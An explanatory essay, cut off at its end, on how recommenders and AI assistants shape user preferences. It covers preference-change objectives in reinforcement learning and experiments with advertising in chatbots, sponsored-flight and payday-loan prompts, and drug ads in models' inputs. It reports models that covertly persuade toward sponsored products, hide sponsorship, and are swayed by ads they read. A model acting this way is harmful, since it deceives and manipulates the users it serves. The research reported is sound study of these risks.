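A system that strictly followed the other standard, her initial preferences, would try to keep her preferences from changing and would treat a new love of jazz as damage. The previous recommender may also have partly shaped the preferences she had when the records began. The paper includes a method for estimating someone's preferences at that point, but not earlier.

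Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty will block some harmless changes, and they combine several imperfect standards to limit the damage from any one. There may be no standard that avoids the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define an AI system's goal when it can influence what people want, and concludes that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

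### A sleep campaign on a video platform

Simulated users change because programmers gave them preferences that can change. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to influence those preferences, and that real settings may differ. They wrote in 2022 that the amount of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

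*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence on part of this process from a large field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user receives about 400 videos a day. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform added a bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in her feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

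The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the chosen group used the app 14.75% more in the late-night hours and 2.18% more overall. After the bonus ended, overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the effect faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, the last one measured.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign's reminders gave the recommender data it had lacked. In their account, it had shown some people too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. With the new data, the system changed its recommendations, and people watched more because the new ones suited them better.

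After the campaign, the chosen group's recommendations contained relatively more videos about games (up 3.9%), anime (2.5%) and sports (1.3%), and fewer about books (down 2.4%) and cars (1.8%). Kinds of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. That counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people like the app more.

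Parts of this account are less certain. Celebrity content gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games did. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way but are too imprecise to be strong evidence. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change. Only 18% of the chosen group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the results imply that a reminder nearly doubled a person's late-night use that week.

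If the account is right, the experiment shows that the system adapted, and people's tastes need not have changed. The account assumes that people already had the tastes the recommender discovered. The lasting effect would then be a form of steering, in which the feed offered different videos and people with the same preferences watched more of them.

The data also don't rule out a change in people's tastes. People in the chosen group became more likely to watch what the system recommended, across almost all kinds of video. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of video within each kind, but say they can't fully exclude a stronger attachment to the platform. A recommender responds to what people watch, so if the campaign had changed their tastes, their feeds would have changed too.

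The experiment also does not show whether users were better off. Longer viewing is weak evidence that they were, especially between 1 and 5 a.m., and Luo and colleagues leave the question open.

A more direct test of changed tastes would show both groups the same randomly chosen videos for a day, some weeks after such a campaign, and compare what they watched. If the groups no longer differed, the recommender's choices had been causing the difference. If they still differed, the people themselves had probably changed, though researchers would need to ask further questions to tell whether their tastes had shifted or only their beliefs about what they would enjoy.

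## AI assistants that recommend sponsored products

A feed influences people through the order of its items and the pictures and ratings beside them, while an AI assistant can also write reasons to choose a particular product. If a commuter asks an assistant for headphones, it may pick three pairs out of thousands and explain why one of them suits the noisy train she mentioned. An advertiser's payment could change which headphones the assistant names or how it describes them, or it could buy an ad below the answer without changing the answer itself.

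### Three routes into an answer

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a week in Lisbon, and a hotel chain has paid to reach people like her.

An assistant's owner can show a hotel's ad in a separate, labeled box. If the model never receives the ad's text, it writes the same answer it would have written without the ad, and the user can ignore the box.

Software can also insert a sentence about the hotel into a finished answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that places ads between the parts of a model's complete answer, leaving the original sentences and their order unchanged. Advertisers write the ads in advance and bid on broad topics, such as hotels or food. The software estimates how well each gap in the answer fits each topic, multiplies each bid by the fit and adds up the results.

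In a hypothetical example, a hotel chain bids 10 cents for "hotels" and 2 cents for "food" to place an ad between paragraphs of an assistant's answer. The gap after the paragraph on where to stay is rated 80% about hotels and 10% about food, so the ad is worth 8.2 cents there. The percentages are reversed after the paragraph on restaurants, so the ad is worth 2.6 cents there. The ad therefore tends to appear when the user is already thinking about hotels. Because the ad's wording is fixed in advance, the company running the assistant can check it for false claims and label it. People may still dislike such ads. Of 48 people whom Xu and colleagues surveyed in April 2025, 31 rated ads in AI answers unacceptable and 2 rated them acceptable.

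The remaining option is to slant the writing itself toward the sponsor. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the usually hidden text that a company uses to tell a model how to behave. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing models to include ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so a company could do this without losing much of the model's general ability.

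Software can also change the probabilities from which the model picks its words. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, raise the probability of tokens that continue a sponsor's name:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^b

where b is the strength of the push. If the next piece of the name had a 5% chance, a push of b = 2 raises it to about 28%. The software starts pushing only after the model has produced the beginning of the name by itself, and it lets the push fade so that the text stays fluent. It also selects ads relevant to the user's question beforehand. But the reward that Lin and colleagues use in training counts brand mentions and natural wording, with no term for whether the product is the best one for the user.

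When a sponsor influences the text of the assistant's answer, the same sentence is both recommendation and advertisement. The woman planning her trip has no separate ad to skip, and there is no obvious place to put an ad label.

### Ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI search

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring ads to ChatGPT. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT does keep ads separate from the generated text and shows them below the answer. The researchers know of no other audit of deployed chatbot ads.

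Google sells ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. It extended them to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Google labels these ads too, but it can place them within a summary as well as above or below it. Both companies keep their ads separate from the generated sentences.

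Early revenue gives a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT users saw ads. Maier and colleagues write that ChatGPT's ad pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. Xu and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, so revenue was about 11 cents per user per year. Even if advertisers paid only a cent per ad shown, the average user would have seen about one ad a month. Ads have probably become more common since then, and the average includes many users who saw none.

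OpenAI could keep labeled ads below ChatGPT's answers and still break the other half of its promise by letting the answers favor advertisers. Checking for this would require comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same questions with and without an advertiser's payment, which outsiders can't easily do. Experiments can show how much would be at stake if a company let its assistant sell products.

### Choosing a book with an assistant

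*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose one book, which they would receive afterward, from a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored". No publisher had paid, and the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

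In January 2026 the researchers compared three versions of the shop: an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, a chat assistant that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and a chat assistant instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In February they tested two variations on the persuasive assistant. In one, people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. In the other, the researchers told the assistant to hide what it was doing. Each version had about 400 participants, and each chat participant talked to one of five models, two Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5).

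| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chat with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chat that hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

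People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the persuasive chat and 22.4% of the time with the search page. Random choice would give 20%, and the search page's rate was not detectably higher, so this headline comparison is close to comparing persuasion with no influence at all. The neutral chat is a better baseline because it differs from the persuasive chat only in the assistant's instructions. About 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chat than with the neutral one. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

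The warning and labels lowered the figure by 5.7 points, but this difference could be due to chance, and the researchers recruited the two groups a few weeks apart. Labels may still help, since with groups of this size the result is consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Even a reduction of about 12 points would leave far more people choosing sponsored books than in the neutral chat.

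Salvi and colleagues asked people whether the system had favored any products and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the average share of the named products that really were sponsored, with people who noticed nothing scoring zero. In the persuasive chat, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but 80% of the products they named were sponsored, so the score was low mainly because most people didn't suspect the assistant. It stayed low even when sponsored products were labeled on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the word "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without connecting it to the assistant's arguments.

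The assistants almost always described sponsored books in glowing terms, and tied them to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than they did the other books. They added caveats and warnings to the other books 55 points more often, or gave them short, flat descriptions. They rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had played down the alternatives, which predicted the choice better than praise did. This is only a correlation, since the assistants chose their own tactics and may have pushed harder with some readers than others.

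It also helps explain why the assistant lost about half of its influence above chance when it hid its aim. To seem impartial, it had to describe the other books more fairly. On average it wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, compared with 67 more when it could sell openly. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion would still have gained, because the discreet assistant sold about 50% more books than the neutral one and fewer than one in six readers noticed any bias.

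### A dollar or the book

These results show that people were steered, and the one-sided descriptions probably also changed what they believed about the books. To test whether people valued what they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues then let each person keep the book or take a $1 bonus instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version of the shop, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

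Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants genuinely convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with a sales pitch would readily have taken the dollar. This is reasonable evidence that readers didn't end up with books they didn't want at all, but the test can't detect smaller losses. If a reader would have valued her own choice at $6 and values the sponsored book at $4, she keeps the book in either case, and the test misses her $2 loss. If both books are worth less than a dollar to her, she takes the cash in either case. With 400 people in each group, chance could also easily hide a difference of five or six percentage points.

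She also makes the decision while she still believes what the assistant told her. In the second half of the test, the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books they had sponsored, then let everyone choose again. In the three persuasive versions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points from roughly 35%, so about one in seven of those who had first kept it changed their mind.

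Much of that 5-point drop may come from annoyance at having been in a manipulated shop, which people can feel even about a book they would have chosen anyway. The share also fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, where the assistant had hardly steered anyone, so the drop may overstate how many people the assistant misled. It could also understate the harm, because the debriefing told people which books were sponsored but did not give them fair descriptions of the ones they had passed over.

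Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, we can better judge whether the assistant's advice served readers' interests. In a real market, a publisher might promote a book because it expects people to like it, so following the promotion could serve the reader. Here, sponsorship gave no indication of whether a reader would like the book. If she would have chosen better than at random from neutral descriptions, following the assistant's advice made her choice worse on average.

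How much this persuasion harms users depends on the other options. Each time an assistant searched the catalog, it got back the five books that best matched its query, one of them sponsored. The readers it persuaded were therefore usually swapping one suitable book for another, and they weren't paying for the book. That may be why so few regretted their choice. An equally persuasive assistant selling loans or used cars could do more harm if the options varied more in quality.

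### An earlier test with two products

In an earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people discussed two products with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 and then said which one they would buy. The researchers told the assistant to steer people subtly toward one product without lying. About 36% of participants would have changed their choice if it had steered them the other way, though the study found a smaller effect than this headline figure suggests.

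This figure is close to the 34 points in the book experiment, but the two measure different things because Werner and colleagues compared a push toward one product with a push toward the other. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people away from what they would have chosen with neutral advice. The purchases were also hypothetical, so nobody had a reason to resist a product they didn't want.

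Of the participants, 61% noticed the steering, a far higher share than among the book buyers. An assistant that keeps returning to one product is easier to catch when there are only two. The assistant still had a significant effect on those who noticed, though a weaker one. The results of the labeled book chat also suggest that people can know an assistant is selling something and still find its reasons convincing.

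Both experiments measured a choice people made right after a single conversation, so they don't show whether an assistant that people consult every week would gradually change what they want. Salvi and colleagues say that repeated use could strengthen the effect, as trust builds, or make people more skeptical.

### Models told to favor a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues explicitly instructed their assistants to persuade, but a company might only hint that its assistant should favor sponsors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such a hint in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt suggesting that they prioritize airlines that paid the booking company a commission. A customer asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

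Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well-off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). Some difference makes sense because a few hundred dollars matters less to a rich traveler, even though the extra money buys them nothing.

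To measure what influenced the models, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth. They describe the odds of a sponsored recommendation as depending on a general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and the commission the company would earn. The commission had the least consistent effect. Maier and colleagues repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model evidently followed the hint to recommend the sponsored flight unless the customer obviously couldn't afford it, rather than calculating the company's profit.

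Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

In a second experiment, customers asked to book a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when a model raised the alternative, it failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus had been among the models least inclined to recommend the expensive flight, yet it almost never disclosed the sponsorship, so a model that resists one kind of conflict of interest may handle another badly.

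A third experiment used services instead of flights. Students asked for help with a math problem, and every model solved it, but many then promoted a sponsored study site that the student no longer needed. Grok 4.1 Fast did this in 47% of answers, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, and GPT-5.1 in none. Other users described serious money problems to models with system prompt instructions to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned them in at most 1% of answers, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%.

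Promoting the sponsored flights can be defended to some extent as part of the models' job, since a human travel agent would also mention airlines that their employer preferred. Wu and colleagues wanted to see how models weigh the interests of two legitimate parties, and gave them no rule for deciding. The defense is much weaker for the loans, because the models were instructed to promote them only if doing so would benefit the user.

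A company can't reliably make its assistant serve customers just by telling it to. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often but didn't stop altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten freely downloadable models, most of them newer, and two of the original OpenAI models. They then tried something Wu and colleagues had not, which was to let the customer push back. They added one short request to the customer's message and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

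| Customer's added request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

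Asking for the table nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations. But the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well. The improvement may come more from the customer saying what she wants than from the table. She had not done so in the original experiment, which left the model free to follow the sponsor's preference.

This suggests that the remedy works less well when users can't state a clear rule for choosing. A traveler can ask for the lowest fare, and the model can look it up, but someone who wants a novel she'll love has no such rule to give. A table of novels would still contain whatever descriptions the assistant wrote. The requests also help only people who suspect that they need them, and most of the book buyers did not.

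Maier and colleagues did not test the requests in their replication of the payday loan experiment, where the ten downloadable models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 answers and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. They counted as promotion any answer that named a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan", including warnings against such loans, but a manual check of 30 answers suggested that this inflated the figure by less than 2%. As they point out, a person in a financial emergency cannot shop around.

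The replication also shows how much these percentages depend on measurement. A separate model labels what each answer recommended. On the same 1,000 answers about flights, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the labeling model. An early mistake in the setup had produced a figure of 4.7%. The effect of the customers' requests was nearly the same with all three labeling models, so comparisons within the experiment are more trustworthy than any single rate.

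### An ad beside the question

All of these models had been instructed to sell. A model without that instruction may still respond to an ad in the text it reads.

Researchers led by Mahmud Omar at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether drug ads change the treatments that AI models recommend, in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that doctors wrote 33 clinical cases and 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose a treatment for each patient. The models sometimes read only the case and sometimes read a real, clearly labeled drug ad just before it, with the patient and treatment options unchanged. The ad described the drug but contained no instruction to recommend it.

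The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers with the ad and 35% without it. In four combinations, the ad moved a model from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the ads moved the three Gemini models by more than 20 points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18. They had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the study, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Language models are therefore not inevitably susceptible to nearby ads.

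The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. They mostly moved the choice among acceptable treatments, so the average patient may have lost little, though two acceptable drugs can differ greatly in price. The researchers did not study prescriptions, costs or patients' health. A doctor checking such an answer against clinical guidelines would have found nothing wrong with it. When the models explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers.

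The difference between a model told to sell and one swayed by nearby text matters for OpenAI's promise because the two problems have different remedies. A company can avoid the first by not instructing the model to sell, but it can avoid the second only by keeping ads out of what the model reads or training the model to disregard them. An ad that appears below a finished answer can't have influenced that answer unless the model had already seen the ad. It could influence the next answer if the software includes the ad in the conversation when the user asks a follow-up question.

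Newer models have replaced most of those used in these experiments. Werner and colleagues used GPT-4, and Wu and colleagues' tests included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The study of book buyers used GPT-5.2, and the drug study used models dating from February 2026. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5.

The book experiment tested whether a model can persuade when told to, and newer models can probably do this at least as well. The flight and drug results may not apply to newer models, because those experiments tested how models respond to a hint or an ad, which developers can change through training. These responses already differ widely between companies' models, so a current model would have to be tested separately.

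### Ads for software that shops

An assistant can also search shops and compare prices for someone by calling outside programs, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A shop's program, known as an MCP server, might receive the words "quiet kettle" and send back ten products, which the assistant reads before it answers. The server's operator can include sponsored products among the ten. The ad then reaches the model as text, as it did in the drug study, even if the assistant's maker has no advertisers.

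In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues made the first broad count of ads aimed at AI agents. They found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%) of the 101,363 servers that anyone could query. Of 122,656 packages that people can download and run on their own computers, 52 served ads. These are minimum figures, because nearly 160,000 other servers required a login and test questions can't trigger every ad. Still, such advertising was rare at that point.

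Advertising networks were preparing to sell more ads aimed at AI agents. Researchers identified 173 of these networks, but only 10 servers mentioned one in their public descriptions. Most of the ads the researchers could trace came from the servers' own operators, usually as affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if someone buys through them. An affiliate link may not make the agent's choice worse, since the operator can attach one to a product its search would have returned anyway. A sponsored item is more likely to change which products the agent sees and in what order.

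Some operators matched ads closely to what the user wanted. Pouryousef and colleagues sent servers the same query several times, then changed the topic or added an intention to buy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets of ads overlapped by 0.94 when the query was repeated. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and adding an intention to buy without changing the topic lowered it by 0.40. The ads were not labeled any better when the user was ready to buy.

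Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% did not name the advertiser, explain why they had appeared, state the commercial relationship or stand apart from ordinary results. About 65% of the links concealed where they led. The lists that web browsers use to block ads matched only 4.5% of the links, mainly because many start at the operator's own address or go straight to a shop.

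Earlier experiments cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording all change which products agents choose. Those experiments used ads designed by researchers, and nobody has measured how much the ads now on MCP servers change what people buy. A person using a search page can see the list and any labels on it. When an agent does the searching, the user sees a label only if the operator includes one and the model passes it on. If the agent also places the order, the user may see only the product and its price.

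## When influence works against a user's interests

Suppose the streaming app keeps promoting gambling streams to the woman who used to open it for documentaries. After several months she prefers the streams and looks for them even when the app isn't promoting them. She says she is happy with it. Has the app worked against her interests?

A recommender system can influence a user without working against her interests. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) defines influence as intervening to change a person's beliefs, desires, emotions or behavior, and treats it as neither good nor bad in itself. Whether it is good or bad depends on how it works and whose interests it serves. Some tests therefore assess whether the user ends up better or worse off, while others assess how the system changed her. The process can be objectionable even if it does her no harm, and Susser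 and Grimaldi point out that some attempts to influence people may be wrong even when they fail.

### Who judges the outcome?

By the simplest test, if a user chooses to watch the streams, they serve her interests. This is in line with the revealed-preference view that Milano and colleagues criticize. The test avoids second-guessing her. But if the app changes her tastes, her choices change too, so the test can never count that change against the app.

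Another test uses the preferences she had before the promotion, as Dixit and Norman did in one of their two calculations. By those preferences, she now spends her evenings on something dull. This test classifies the gambling streams as against her interests, but it does the same to anything she has learned to love.

Judging by her later preferences gives the opposite answer. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without forbidding any. They consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's objection that a manipulative nudge can change the preferences people use to judge it. He suggests requiring that people approve of the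 nudge both before and after it.

Some philosophers instead judge a person's interests by what she would want if she were better informed. Richard Brandt described an ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Nobody can consult such a judge, but David Braybrooke applied a milder version of the idea to advertising. He argued that shoppers with better information and more choice might want different things.

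Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, replied that this is true of every desire, since people in a tropical paradise wouldn't want shelter. Nobody knows all the facts about a product either. He considers a desire rational if it rests on relevant information, which he defines as information about how to satisfy other desires the person already has. Even this modest standard can count against the gambling streams, because if the woman hopes to win money, the true odds are relevant, and the streams have misled her about them.

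Finally, some things may be good for her whatever she prefers, such as sleep, friends and enough money for the rent. John Waide takes roughly this approach in an essay in Vaidya's *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*. He criticizes advertising that links products with friendship, esteem or excitement, which the products seldom provide. He accepts Arrington's argument that such advertising leaves people free to choose, but he objects to the virtues and vices it encourages. He admits that he would eventually need an account of what is good for human beings.

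### Two selves in one user

All these tests are harder to apply when a person's own preferences conflict. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that he loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, he might have been glad of more.

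Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After that, whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. The reflective self can end the session only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

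where v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time, q is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another, and p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing.

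Suppose an item is worth 1.5 to her, her time is worth 1, and she wants 10 items on average. The company then tries two changes:

| Feed | Items she wants | Items after she has had enough | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen her sessions from 10 items to 14, so the company can't tell from session length which one helped her. If the company makes the second feed even harder to stop, her net value falls to zero at 15 items. Beyond that point she is better off staying away, so she quits. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

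The company in this model wants to make users happy but mistakes their behavior for their preferences. Gripping content isn't always bad for users. If the items that hold the impulsive self's attention are also worth more to the reflective self, engagement and net value can rise together up to a point.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is convincing in the chips example, but less so for someone who is needlessly ashamed of enjoying romance novels. The model also holds both selves' tastes fixed. It can describe a viewer who watches gambling streams every night and wishes she didn't, but it provides no way to evaluate a change that her reflective self has come to approve of as well.

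### Bob and the conspiracy videos

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* deals with that harder case. Reinforcement learning normally uses a single reward function, which gives each action a fixed value in each situation. The paper instead gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the value that the person in state of mind θ places on the system taking action a and moving the world from situation s to situation s′. The system's actions can also change θ. Because θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, the notation does not distinguish a change in belief from a change in preference. It is useful because it can express what someone in one state of mind thinks of an action that reaches him in another.

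The paper's main example is Bob, who objects to conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer. If it then leaves him alone, he returns to his original outlook. These are his reward functions:

| What the system does | Value to Bob with his original outlook | Value to Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

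Before he believes in conspiracy theories, Bob wants the system never to show them to him, even if he later became a believer. As a believer, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no single plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his two outlooks favor opposite plans.

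Engineers therefore have to decide whose evaluation the system should maximize. The paper compares eight options:

| Objective | Which evaluation counts | What Bob sees | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His outlook at each step | Conspiracy theories, if the system plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His outlook at the end | Conspiracy theories | Ignores all his earlier objections |
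| Initial reward | His outlook at the start | None, unless he starts as a believer | Locks in the outlook he starts with |
| Natural shifts reward | The outlooks he would have had without the system | None | Can still push people into things they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | His outlook at each step, but the system must not alter how his outlook develops | None | Rules out helpful influence too |
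| Myopic reward | His present outlook, for the present step only | None, unless he is already a believer | Ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose correctly |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook he could have | None | Often allows only inaction |

Reinforcement learning recommenders that maximize engagement implicitly use real-time reward. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so a system that plans only two steps ahead leaves him alone. Under final reward, a system that plans just one step ahead would show him conspiracy theories, because he values the first video at 100 once he has seen it. The paper compares final reward to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished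 answers, which can reward an answer for flattering the rater.

Relying on Bob's initial outlook, which seems safer, works only if that outlook is good. If he starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system will keep recommending them, and if he drifts away from them on his own, it will push him back toward them.

Even a good starting point can lead a system to work against a user's interests. Derek, another of the paper's characters, badly wants to be a poet, but if he became one, he would be unhappy and come to dislike the life. A system that maximizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The natural shifts objective does the same, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition. Once he is a poet, both objectives serve his old preferences at the expense of his current ones.

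A myopic system would push Derek into poetry too. It would also choose clickbait, which pleases readers at first but later makes them trust the site less. Planning further ahead removes the incentive for bad influence in the clickbait example but creates one in Bob's.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability," which means that a plan must be at least as good as doing nothing when judged from every outlook the person could have. Among the plans that qualify, the system picks one that it can't improve from one outlook without making it worse from another. This extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test to longer plans. It protects Bob, because any plan that includes conspiracy theories is worse than doing nothing when judged from his original outlook. But a plan can be ruled out by any outlook, even a foolish one, so the system will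 often have to do nothing.

According to the paper, defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob is so satisfied as a believer requires adding up satisfaction over time and comparing the satisfaction of two different outlooks on one scale. Philosophers dispute both steps. Bob can't solve the problem by objecting more strongly. If Bob before his conversion could change his −100 to −1,000 to outvote Bob the believer, the believer could raise his 100 in response, and so on without end.

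The paper's example of Diana shows a more basic difficulty. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she is glad of them once one has got her moving. Her example has exactly the same numbers and rules of change as Bob's, yet many people would say the trainer may nudge Diana but the recommender should not convert Bob. No rule that uses only those numbers can give both answers.

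### How the influence worked

Bob and Diana may differ in how the influence works on them. Many tests of process ask whether the influence is manipulation, but philosophers define manipulation differently. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that it has to be hidden from its target. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar disagree. They hold that people can be aware of manipulation, and know how it works, without escaping it, and Ashton and Franklin (2022) agree in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

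A label that the viewer notices and understands may be enough to prevent manipulation if manipulation must be hidden, but it may not be enough if manipulation can also be open. In the earlier book experiment, more than half of the people who got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

Other definitions of manipulation concern weaknesses in how people decide. Aylsworth describes several in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, including Shlomo Sher's, under which a marketing tactic is manipulative if the marketer intends it to work by deception or by playing on a vulnerability in the audience's normal decision-making. Sher's definition fits a casino that deliberately seeks out people who can't stop gambling. It fits less well when a recommender finds the same people by maximizing clicks, because perhaps nobody intended to target them.

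Robert Noggle's account doesn't depend on intention in this way. He describes "quasi-beliefs", which people act on as they do on beliefs, though they didn't form them by reasoning and wouldn't assert them even to themselves. A woman may know that the casino wins in the long run, but months of watching jackpots have left her feeling that a win is close. Telling her the odds won't help much, since she already knows them. Noggle finds desires that arise this way "deeply repugnant" even when they turn out to be good for the person.

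### Would she accept how the want arose?

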